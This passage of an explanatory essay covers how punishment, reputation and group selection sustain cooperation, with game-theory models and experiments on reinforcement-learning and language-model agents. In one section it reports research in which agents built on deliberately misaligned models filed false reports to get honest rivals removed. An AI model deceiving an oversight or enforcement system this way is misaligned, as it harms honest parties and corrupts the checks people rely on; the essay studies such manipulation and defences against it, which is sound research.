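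LOLA brought no such benefit in Hawk-Dove, where two doves share food, a hawk takes everything from a dove, and two hawks injure each other. Under both learning rules, most agents became nearly pure hawks or doves, in proportions that matched the game's mixed equilibrium, but the LOLA population took longer to settle. A single LOLA agent trained against itself had played hawk 70 per cent of the time, which left both sides worse off, so self-play was a poor predictor of how the population would behave.

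In Rock-Paper-Scissors, policy gradient produced three groups of specialists and a continuing cycle among them. LOLA led every agent to choose at random, even when 70 per cent of the population learned naively. That loss of variety could be a drawback in training that relies on a range of exploiters.

Bouteiller and colleagues did not test the prisoner's dilemma, but their formulas imply that policy gradient and LOLA both lead to defection in the one-shot donation game. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by the same amount, c, whatever its partner does, so an agent can't change what its partner learns. The terms that LOLA adds to policy gradient are therefore exactly zero. In a repeated game, an agent's moves can affect what its partner learns, and the two rules can diverge. Bouteiller and colleagues left repeated games and non-random pairing to later work.

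## Can punishment keep exploiters out?

In a two-player game, an agent can answer a defector by refusing to cooperate in the next round. This works badly in a group, because an agent that stops contributing also hurts the members who did nothing wrong. Costly punishment lets an agent target one defector by giving up some of its own payoff to lower the defector's.

### What punishment does to the payoffs

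Economists study costly punishment in the public goods game, a social dilemma for groups. In a common version, four agents each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every agent, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token contributed while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each agent ends up with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, but only 20 if nobody contributes. A single defector among three full contributors ends up with 44, while each contributor gets 24.

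After seeing the contributions, each agent may spend tokens to punish others, and each token spent takes three from the target. Suppose each contributor who punishes spends 2 tokens on each defector.

| One defector, three contributors | Defector earns | Punishing contributor earns | Other contributor earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 44 | – | 24 |
| Two contributors punish | 32 | 22 | 24 |
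| All three punish | 26 | 22 | – |

An agent that defects alone gains 12 if nobody punishes. Two punishers cancel that gain, and three turn it into a loss of 6.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000) and again in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). In the design that Sigmund (2007) describes, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the early rounds and rose quickly once punishment became possible, even when the experimenters formed new groups every round and players knew they would never meet again. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, uses this research as a benchmark for language models and puts average contributions in the last round at 3.0 of 20 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it. (Sigmund's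 figure is higher, at almost 100 per cent.)

People sometimes punish strangers they will never meet again, even though they cannot benefit if those strangers reform. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment and found that negative emotions towards defectors were its immediate cause.

### Who pays for the punishing?

When two contributors punish and a third does not, the third earns 24 and the punishers earn 22. The third is a second-order free rider, and selection favours it over the punishers as long as there is anyone to punish.

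Suppose everyone in a large population contributes, and a share y also punishes. A rare defector meets 3y punishers on average, and each reduces its earnings by 6 tokens, so it earns 44 − 18y, while everyone else earns 32. Defectors stay out only if y is above two thirds. Below that they spread, which raises the punishers' costs. If nobody defects, punishers and other contributors earn the same, so the share of punishers can drift below two thirds without any visible change in behavior, just as the share of tit-for-tat players could drift among unconditional cooperators.

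Punishers also have trouble spreading when they are rare. A lone punisher among three defectors contributes 20 tokens, gets 8 back and spends 6 on punishment. That leaves it with 2 tokens, while agents in all-defector groups have 20 each. Punishing may benefit the punisher more than it costs, for example if the target starts contributing and stays in the group. But Henrich and Boyd (2001), citing earlier work by Boyd and Richerson, note that punishment can then spread only to a modest frequency, because contributors who leave the punishing to others still exploit the punishers.

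### Proposed solutions

In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson point out that the cost of punishing falls as defectors become rare, whereas the cost of contributing does not. In the example, contributing costs an agent 12 tokens however few defectors there are. Punishing costs an average of 0.6 tokens per round if each of the other members defects 10 per cent of the time, and 0.06 if each defects 1 per cent of the time. Even a weak force in favour of punishers can outweigh a cost that small. In their model, that force is selection among groups, since groups with many punishers cooperate more. The falling cost alone would not be enough, because punishers never do better than contributors who don't punish, and the cost is low only once punishment has already made defection rare.

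Conformist copying could provide the force instead. Henrich and Boyd assume that people mostly copy whoever is successful but also have a slight tendency to copy the majority. That tendency would have to be strong to outweigh the 12 tokens gained by defecting, but a weak one could outweigh the 0.06 tokens saved by not punishing. An even weaker one could be enough if agents also punished those who fail to punish. If each agent neglects each duty 1 per cent of the time, punishing non-punishers costs only about 0.0012 tokens per round. Once conformity makes this practice common, agents earn more by punishing defectors than by letting them off, and so earn more by cooperating than by defecting. A designer can build conformity into the copying rule, but conformity favours whatever is already common, so it protects a population of non-punishers just as well.

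Punishing non-punishers can also work without conformity if the penalties are large enough. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, analysed "moralistic" strategies, which cooperate, punish defectors and punish anyone who fails to punish. Suppose one member of a group of four defects by mistake, and moralists make up a share y of the population. Another member who does not punish loses 6 tokens for each moralist among the remaining two, or 12y on average. A moralist spends 2 tokens on punishing the defector and 2 on each non-punisher among the remaining two, or 2 + 4(1 − y) on average. Moralists therefore do better once y exceeds three eighths. Occasional mistakes keep exposing non-punishers, so their share cannot simply drift upward. This solution requires that moralists are already common and that agents can see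 who failed to punish.

Institutions make it easier to see who isn't supporting punishment. In a 2010 model by Karl Sigmund and three colleagues, agents pay into a punishment fund before the game, without knowing whether anyone will defect, much as taxpayers fund a police force. If the payment is 2 tokens, full contributors earn 30 instead of 32, even in rounds without defectors. But anyone who does not pay is visible in every round, and the fund can fine them. An agent that saves 2 tokens and is fined 18 does worse immediately, so willingness to support punishment can't drift away unnoticed. If the fund doesn't fine non-payers, they gain 2 tokens every round, and the fund erodes faster than punishment by individuals would. In the 2010 model, funds did better than individual punishers only if they also punished second-order free riders.

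Other proposals address the problem of getting started. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which group members punish cheats collectively. A punisher that waits until enough others are ready to join in avoids the losses of acting alone. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* combines selection among groups with letting individuals stay out of the game, so that defectors cannot exploit everyone. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that selection among individuals can be enough if, among other things, free riders reform after being punished. In *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), punishers recover from defectors part of what they lost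 to defection. This reduces the second-order problem, but it requires a way to take payoffs from defectors and return them to the punisher.

### "Or anything else"

Boyd and Richerson showed that moralistic punishment can stabilise any behaviour that leaves the individual worse off, whether or not it benefits the group. Punishment works the same way whether the rule is that everyone must put 20 tokens in the pot or that everyone must destroy 12 tokens and contribute nothing. In both cases, the other three group members each spend 2 tokens to punish anyone who breaks the rule.

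| Rule | Each earns if all obey | A lone rule-breaker earns | Each earns with no rule and no contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put 20 tokens in the pot | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| Destroy 12 tokens | 8 | 2 | 20 |

Breaking either rule saves an agent 12 tokens and brings a penalty of 18, so the agent ends up 6 tokens worse off. Punishment sustains a rule as long as the penalty exceeds what an agent saves by breaking it, whether or not the rule benefits the group. The second rule is as stable as the first, even though everyone would be better off without it. If agents also punish those who fail to punish, no agent can stop enforcing the rule without being punished.

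Conformity and institutions have the same limitation. People who copy the majority can copy bad behaviour, and a fund can fine people for contributing as easily as for not contributing. Punishment can therefore solve the problem of drift towards unconditional cooperators without ensuring that the behaviour it protects is cooperative. If AI agents in training all follow a rule and punish anyone who breaks it, the designer learns only that enforcement works. To find out whether the rule is good, the designer has to compare the group's earnings with and without it, and separately check its effect on anyone outside the group, including people.

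Something other than punishment has to select the good rules. The designer can write them, or groups with better rules can outcompete others.

### Antisocial punishment and the cost to winners

In most of these models, cooperators punish defectors, but people do not always behave that way. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the four-player game in a range of societies, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some places, people also punished those who contributed more than they did, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. One explanation is that free riders were taking revenge on the contributors who punished them. Each free rider who spends 2 tokens punishing a contributor cancels the effect of a contributor who spends 2 punishing a free rider, so with enough antisocial punishment, the option to punish no longer raises contributions.

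Other experiments also undermine the assumption that punishers are cooperators. The review *Punishment* describes a one-shot public goods game in which free riders punished as much as cooperators. Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but competition did not change how much they punished cooperators. If this also holds for AI agents, a designer could not rely on competition between groups to suppress punishment of cooperators.

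Even well-aimed punishment may not make people better off. In "Winners don't punish", Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak (2008) let pairs of people choose between cooperation, defection and costly punishment in a repeated game. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned the most tended not to punish.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton replied later that year that such games may be too short to show the benefit of punishment. In the four-player example, three punishers spend 6 tokens and take 18 from the defector, so the group loses 24. A defector that reforms adds 12 tokens per round to the group's earnings, so the group recovers its loss in two rounds and gains from then on. In their experiment with a much longer game, groups that could punish eventually earned more than groups that could not. By then, members rarely had to punish anyone because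 the threat was usually enough.

The correlation between punishing and low earnings is also hard to interpret, because someone with an uncooperative partner earns less and has more reason to punish. In a two-player game, a player can instead retaliate by refusing to help, which saves money, whereas punishing costs money.

These replies defend punishment as a benefit to the group, but they don't solve the second-order problem. If a long game makes everyone richer, a member that never punishes shares in the gain and still earns more than one that punishes, so selection within the group would favour never punishing.

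### A rule about berries

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn to punish. They used reinforcement learning to train populations of 12 neural networks, eight of which played in each episode. The agents moved around a grid and collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, but it took effect only after 100 time steps, when it cut the value of every further berry to 1 point. The delay made it hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

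The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboo. Under the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour to the other agents. The third kept this useful taboo and added an arbitrary one, so eating a particular harmless berry also changed an agent's colour. Any agent could fire a punishing beam at another. The punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target's colour showed that it had broken a taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

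Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, while those with one first became better at punishing and then ate fewer forbidden berries. The arbitrary taboo sped this up because it gave agents more violations to practise punishing. Populations with both taboos avoided poison better throughout, and they did not relapse into punishing innocent agents, as some populations with only the useful taboo did. But their total reward was higher only in the middle stages of training. Each successful punishment reduced the group's reward by 20 points, and some of this loss came from enforcing a pointless rule.

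A later version of the work appeared in 2022 as "Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents". The 2020 experiment shows that simple learners can learn both to obey rules and to enforce them from rewards alone, but it avoids the hardest problems. Punishing a violator earned an agent a net reward, so there was no second-order dilemma, and the environment supplied the rules and marked anyone who broke them. The agents could not tell a useful taboo from a useless one and enforced both, as Boyd and Richerson would have predicted.

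### Language models that can punish

Language models learn about fairness and punishment from their training text, so researchers can study enforcement without first teaching it. Most experiments on this from 2025 and 2026 put existing models into a game and record what they do. The agents don't reproduce, so the results show which behaviors selection would start from, but not whether those behaviors would survive it.

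In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without in each of 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The table shows some of the results beside those of an earlier human experiment.

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
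|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did while hardly ever punishing. But the Llama and GPT-4o groups contained no free riders, so there was little to punish, and this is not clear evidence that rewards can replace punishment. Their cooperation looks more like a habit than a response to a threat, and the results do not show whether it would last if an exploiter joined. The o1-mini agents, which reason at length before answering, contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 per cent of their choices, and they mostly stayed in the group without sanctions.

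Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in the four-player game, with and without punishment. Contributions in the last round were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower with punishment, whereas in people punishment had raised contributions by about 12. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, but the largest model did the opposite. Revenge does not explain the punishment of high contributors, because agents that had been punished were not noticeably more likely to punish in the next round. Teo cautions that the choice of targets was unstable, and that the software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer.

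Models can also be willing to punish at a cost. *Outraged AI* (2025) made them bystanders who saw one player treat another unfairly over 60 trials, and concluded that they gave more weight to emotion than to cost. In one experiment with selection, agents based on Google's Gemini punished too much. Designers therefore cannot assume that all language models have the same tendency to punish, and newer models may behave differently from all of these.

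Groups of language models can also enforce norms by talking. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Agents rated their group members after each round, and low ratings made it harder to get into future groups. The ratings barely changed the later behaviour of agents who had contributed too little, with an estimated effect of 0.068, while group discussion added 0.390. Fewer than 1 per cent of agents lost their place in the community altogether. But discussion did not reliably raise average contributions, and in some models it lowered them. Over time, the agents increasingly agreed to keep contributing whatever they already did, which stabilised cooperation at its existing level.

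Well-meaning agents can also adopt the wrong norms. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents that shared a resource proposed community norms and voted on them. Groups told to be altruistic sometimes harvested too little and starved. With smaller models, groups told to be selfish often survived longer.

Dishonest agents can also use enforcement against honest ones. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated agents that competed as social media marketers, chatbot services or fishing fleets and could report one another for breaking rules. Under the simplest system, any report removed its target. Some agents ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to these settings. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, these agents filed false reports against honest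 rivals, and the system removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing agents that overfished left more fish for everyone else.

Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and increasing the penalty for repeated abuse. No version worked best in every setting, but combining the two measures resisted manipulation more consistently than the simple system did. This approach works only if someone can check enough reports to know which agents to believe.

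## Can reputation keep exploiters out?

A punisher gives up some of its own payoff to harm a defector, whereas an agent that refuses to help a defector keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping. If agents know how a stranger has treated others, they can withhold help from exploiters they have never met. This is the basis of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps someone because observers will then be more willing to help it.

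### Image scoring

The standard model comes from *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). Every agent starts life with a score of zero, which rises by one each time the agent helps and falls by one each time it refuses. Each agent's strategy is a number k, and the agent helps anyone whose score is at least k. In one simulation of 100 agents, where the recipient of help gained ten times what the helper lost, k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps strangers, had displaced all others after 166 generations.

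A simpler version shows how much agents need to know. An agent now has a good score if it helped the last time someone asked, and a bad score if it refused. Discriminators help everyone except recipients they know to be bad, and they know any given recipient's score with probability q. Suppose nearly everyone is a discriminator. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a discriminator pays c and receives b. A rare defector pays nothing and receives help only from donors who do not know its score, so it earns (1 − q)b on average. Discriminators do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

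qb > c

With b = 2 and c = 1, agents must know more than half of their partners' scores. They must also interact for long enough, because defectors start with a clean record. Nowak and Sigmund calculate that the average number of rounds must exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c), if each agent is either a donor or a recipient in each round.

| Chance of knowing a score (q) | Discriminator earns | Defector earns | Average rounds must exceed |
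|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | No number is enough |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The chance q tends to fall as a population grows. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up, on average, 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100. A designer who publishes every agent's record can keep q high at any population size.

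### Why refusing a defector backfires

Image scoring ignores who asked for help, so an agent that refuses a defector gets the same bad score as the defector. The refusal saves c, but on average the agent will be a recipient once before it can restore its score by helping someone, and a donor that knows its score will then refuse it. Among discriminators, the expected loss is qb. Refusing a defector therefore loses the agent more than it saves whenever qb > c, which is also the condition for keeping defectors out. With b = 2, c = 1 and q = 1, the agent saves 1 and loses 2 on average.

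Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) never refuse anyone, so in a long game they earn more than discriminators as long as discriminators are common and a few defectors remain. Tit-for-tat doesn't have this weakness, because it has an advantage over ALLC when defectors are present. Without defectors, discriminators and ALLC earn the same, and their shares of the population drift. Defectors can return once discriminators fall below c/(qb) of the population, which is one half in this example. When Nowak and Sigmund added mutation to their simulations, they saw endless cycles from defectors to discriminators to ALLC and back. Cooperation lasted much longer when they left out ALLC.

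People use reputations anyway. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which Swiss students could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4. Everyone could see whom the recipient had helped or refused before. According to *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, experiments show that people reward those who were generous to others. One possible reason is that people consider who was refused when they judge a refusal.

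### Justified refusal

Under a richer norm, a donor can justifiably refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation and keep its own good reputation, but it loses that reputation if it refuses a recipient with a good one. Theorists call a norm first-order if it considers only the donor's act, second-order if it also considers the recipient's reputation, and third-order if it considers the donor's reputation as well.

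Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all third-order norms in which a reputation is either good or bad. These norms take into account the act and the reputations of both the donor and the recipient. These can combine in eight ways, and a norm may judge each combination good or bad, which gives 256 rules for judging. Combining these with 16 rules for deciding whom to help gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, sustain cooperation. According to Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, populations that use them cooperate fully and other norms cannot invade when all information is public.

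Under all eight norms, helping a good recipient is good, refusing one is bad, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without penalty. The norms differ on three cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps one, and a bad donor who refuses one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight combinations.

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, single out a member of this family that needs only second-order information. Under stern judging, an agent gains a good reputation by helping agents with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and otherwise gets a bad reputation. In the example below, Ann helps everyone, Ben and Cal help only agents with good reputations, and Dee starts by defecting. All four begin with good reputations.

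| Event | Image scoring | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Dee refuses Ann | Dee becomes bad | Dee becomes bad |
| Ben refuses Dee | Ben becomes bad | Ben stays good |
| Ben asks Cal for help | Cal refuses and becomes bad | Cal helps and stays good |
| Ann helps Dee | Ann stays good | Ann becomes bad |
| Dee helps Cal | Dee becomes good | Dee becomes good |

Under image scoring, one defection leads to two more refusals and gives bad reputations to two agents that were only trying to discriminate. Stern judging protects their reputations and gives Ann a bad one for helping indiscriminately, so ALLC falls behind whenever anyone has a bad reputation. Dee can regain a good reputation with a single good act. Simple standing, another of the leading eight, would let Ann stay good. Her only disadvantage would then be the payoff she gives up to help Dee, but this is enough for selection to act against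 ALLC if mistakes keep giving some agents bad reputations.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) goes beyond the leading eight and characterises all the evolutionarily stable norms for public reputations, including cases with errors and costly punishment.

### Refusal as cheap punishment

Justified refusal can also support contributions to a group. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) models groups whose members first decide whether to contribute to a shared project at a net cost of C, then help one another over many periods. "Shunners" contribute, and afterwards refuse help to anyone who did not. Each refusal saves a shunner the cost of helping, c, and leaves its reputation intact. Second-order free riders, who contribute but help everyone, do worse because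 they lose c each time they help somebody in bad standing. Occasional mistakes make this solution more stable, because they keep producing agents that a shunner can justifiably refuse.

In a large group without mistakes, shunners resist defectors if

(b − c)/(1 − w) > C

where w is the chance of another period of mutual help. With b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.95, members will contribute to a project that costs each of them up to 20. Groups of 100 and a 5 per cent error rate lower the limit to about 17.9. The project's value to the group does not appear in the condition, so the threat of refusal can sustain a harmful project as well as a useful one, just as costly punishment can.

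Shunners also have trouble getting started. Suppose a population already practises mutual help but ignores the project. When a few shunners refuse non-contributors, everyone else sees unjustified refusals and stops helping the shunners. The longer mutual help lasts, the more they lose. A designer who wants reputation to enforce a new rule must therefore introduce the rule to many agents at once. (The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's history.)

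If withholding help works, costly punishment adds less. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, find that such punishment is efficient only in a narrow range of conditions. But reputation has its own second-order free-rider problem if gathering and sharing information uses up an agent's resources. An agent that doesn't contribute still benefits from the information others gather and share, so the norm has to lower that agent's reputation.

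### When observers disagree

The leading eight were stable in models where everyone agreed on who was good. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gave each agent its own list of reputations. Agents saw 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misread 5 per cent of what they saw. In each simulation, 50 agents chose between one of the leading eight, ALLC and unconditional defection (ALLD), with b = 5 and c = 1. The table shows how often the population used six of the leading eight and how often it defected.

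| Norm | Time at the norm | Time at ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| Judging | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| L1 (no common name) | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The remaining two norms also appeared less than 1 per cent of the time. The figure for judging is misleading, because agents that used that norm came to regard everyone as bad and never helped.

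Stern judging fails because one disagreement about reputation leads to more. Suppose Ben refuses to help Dee, whom Ann considers good and Cal considers bad. Ann now thinks Ben is bad and Cal thinks he is good, although both saw the same act and apply the same norm. They will then disagree about the next agent that helps or refuses Ben. In the simulations, stern-judging agents eventually assigned reputations at random. Image scoring avoids this particular problem because it ignores the recipient's reputation, so observers who see an act correctly will judge it the same way.

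Simple standing, stern judging and two other norms also let defectors clear their names by refusing each other, because they give a bad agent a good reputation for refusing another bad agent. In mixed populations, agents using these four norms regarded between 31 and 50 per cent of unconditional defectors as good. Defectors acquire good reputations more easily as their numbers grow.

Consistent standing requires two agents in bad standing to help each other before they can regain good standing. It was the only norm that did well against both unconditional cooperators (ALLC) and unconditional defectors (ALLD), but cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent, and some norms that differed from consistent standing in a single judgement could invade.

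Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat cope with mistakes, so *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* examines agents that sometimes help those with bad reputations or judge them leniently. For the leading eight, however, generosity does not restore stable cooperation under imperfect information. Graded scores are more promising, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. If reputation is a number that changes slightly after each act, one misreading need not give a good agent a bad reputation.

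The most direct fix is to make agents agree about each other's reputations. Hilbe and colleagues expect that norms that fail when opinions are private could sustain full cooperation if agents shared and discussed what they saw. Software agents could all consult one public record, but cooperation would then depend on who can write to it.

### False reports and new identities

Suppose every agent can look up its partner's record, but a share s of the entries are false, so some helpers appear bad and some defectors appear good. If the norm permits justified refusal and nearly everyone discriminates, discriminators earn (b − c)(1 − s) on average, while a rare defector earns bs. With b = 2 and c = 1, discriminators earn more than the defector only if fewer than one third of entries are false.

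That calculation assumes errors affect everyone equally. Dishonest agents can do more damage with fewer lies if they praise each other and accuse their most successful rivals. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing agents made accusations of this kind, so a public record needs the same checks on reporters that helped in that case.

A defector can escape even a perfectly accurate record by taking a new identity. Under image scoring with k = 0, discriminators help strangers because a newcomer's score is zero. Suppose agents alternate between giving and receiving, and a defector buys a new identity at price i each time it refuses to help. It earns b − i per pair of turns, whereas a discriminator earns b − c. Reputation can then keep the defector out only if a new identity costs more than helping. If agents can open accounts for free, the condition qb > c offers no protection, because donors can no longer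 learn anything from the record about the agent behind the account.

Treating strangers as bad would remove the incentive to change identity, but it could also prevent cooperation from starting. Nowak and Sigmund show that if every agent uses k = 0 and starts with a score below zero, nobody ever helps. Cooperation can still win if no more than about 74 per cent of agents start below zero. A designer could therefore give an initial group good scores and make later arrivals earn theirs.

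In training, the designer can assign permanent identities, but must also decide whether an agent's copies inherit its record. Nowak and Sigmund assume that offspring start from zero. An AI designer who does the same gives every copy of a successful defector a clean record. If copies inherit the record, partners know what to expect from them, unless a mutation has changed their behaviour.

### Agents that choose their partners

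An agent that can seek out cooperative partners has less need to refuse bad ones, which might avoid the dilemma of image scoring. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) tested partner choice with small neural networks that learned by reinforcement to maximise their own reward. In each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and picked one to play with. The chosen agent could not decline. Two cooperators earned 3 each, and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one agent defected, it earned 4 and the cooperator earned nothing.

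Agents that met at random learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, the population went through four phases:

1. The agents had not yet learned to choose well, so cooperating brought no future benefit and nearly everyone defected.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at finding cooperators, and mostly exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents learned to cooperate only with partners that had cooperated last time. Exploitation fell, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was more common.
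4. After about 15,000 episodes, most interactions were cooperative and most agents used this conditional strategy.

Anastassacos and colleagues call the conditional strategy tit-for-tat, but it responds to what a partner did to anyone, so it is closer to image scoring. It also shares image scoring's flaw, because an agent that punished a defector looked like a defector in the next round, and others chose it less often. During the third phase, unconditional cooperators earned the most, because they never lost partners by punishing and they benefited from the punishment that others carried out. The agents learned separately and did not copy one another. If the designer had started copying the highest earners at that point, unconditional cooperators would have multiplied and the population would have lost its protection against defectors.

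The outcome also depended on exploration, the rate at which agents tried random actions. Agents that explored too little did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. More exploration moved agents through the phases faster but reduced cooperation at the end, since random defections harm cooperators and can provoke retaliation.

### Language models as judges

Language models already have tendencies in how they judge who deserves a good reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who helped or refused to help a recipient. Each description included the recipient's reputation, and the model had to judge the donor good or bad.

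Nearly all the models rated helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but their ratings of refusing to help one differed. Within most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

The researchers then set b/c = 5 and simulated 100 people who fully adopted a norm's verdicts and tended to imitate whoever earned more. The table gives the results when everyone agreed on each person's reputation.

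| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Interactions with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

All four norms count helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad.

The ranking of the models depended on whether their verdicts reached everyone. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation when reputations were public but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose verdicts were close to image scoring, supported only moderate cooperation, which fell only slightly when people disagreed about reputations.

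GPT-4o's norm was close to simple standing, but it led to little cooperation because the model sometimes excused people who refused to help those with good reputations. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the context of the request affected their judgments even more.

Instructions can change a model's norm, though not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues told models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, every model they tested this way moved towards image scoring. Image scoring helps if reputations are private, but simple standing and stern judging both do better if reputations are shared. Because asking for more cooperation may reduce it, a designer who uses a language model as a judge should specify the norm and test it.

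These simulations assume that everyone follows the judge, and newer models may judge differently from the ones in the study. The low ratings in the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may also give little weight to their reputations.

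## Does it help to select whole groups?

Second-order free riders can undermine both punishment and reputation because they compete with members of their own group that give up resources to enforce cooperation. A designer can remove this competition within groups by scoring whole groups, then copying every member of the best groups and deleting every member of the worst.

### Change between groups and within them

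The Price equation relates a change in the share of cooperators to the covariance between fitness and cooperation. Assume exact copying and groups of equal size, and let X be the share of cooperators in a group and F the group's average fitness. The equation then splits into two terms:

f̄ Δx = Cov(F, X) + E[Cov(f, p) within a group]

The between-group term, Cov(F, X), is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more copies. The within-group term is the covariance inside each group, averaged over all groups, and it is negative when defectors leave more copies than the cooperators in their group.

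Suppose 20 agents, half of them cooperators, live in two groups of ten. Each plays the one-shot donation game with everyone in its group, and its fitness depends on its average payoff per partner, with b = 3 and c = 1. If one group has eight cooperators and the other has two, defectors earn 1.33 more than cooperators in both groups. But the average payoff is 1.6 in the more cooperative group and only 0.4 in the other.

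| Cooperators in each group | Between-group term | Within-group term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.18 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.32 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Cooperators become less common within every mixed group, yet they increase overall if the groups differ enough. Hamilton's rule gives the same answers. Relatedness r is 0.29 when the cooperators are split eight and two, which is below the threshold of 1/3 here, and 0.6 when they are split nine and one, which is above it. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, therefore treats kin selection and multilevel selection (selection on groups as well as on the individuals within them) as two perspectives on one process. He adds that biologists disagree about whether the two remain equivalent when the effects of agents' actions are not simply additive.

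Selecting whole groups helps cooperators if every member of a group leaves the same number of copies, set by the group's average score. The within-group term then disappears, and cooperators gain whenever groups differ in their share of cooperators, even with a split of eight and two. Progress may be slow, since only a tenth of the variation lies between groups when a designer fills groups of ten at random. Grouping alone does not help, because if the designer forms new groups at random every generation and still copies agents by their individual scores, r is about zero and cooperators decline.

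### Group scores can favour naive agents

Scoring groups removes the advantage of defecting, but it can also favour agents that are easy to exploit. In the ten-round donation game, an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) and an unconditional defector (ALLD) earn 20 between them, whereas tit-for-tat and ALLD earn 2. If both players belong to the group, its total is therefore 18 higher with ALLC than with tit-for-tat.

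Groups without defectors do better still, since two cooperators earn 40 together. Selection between groups therefore removes defectors, but while any remain it actively favours ALLC over tit-for-tat, where selection on individuals would favour tit-for-tat. (Tit-for-tat could still raise the group's total if its refusals taught other members to cooperate.)

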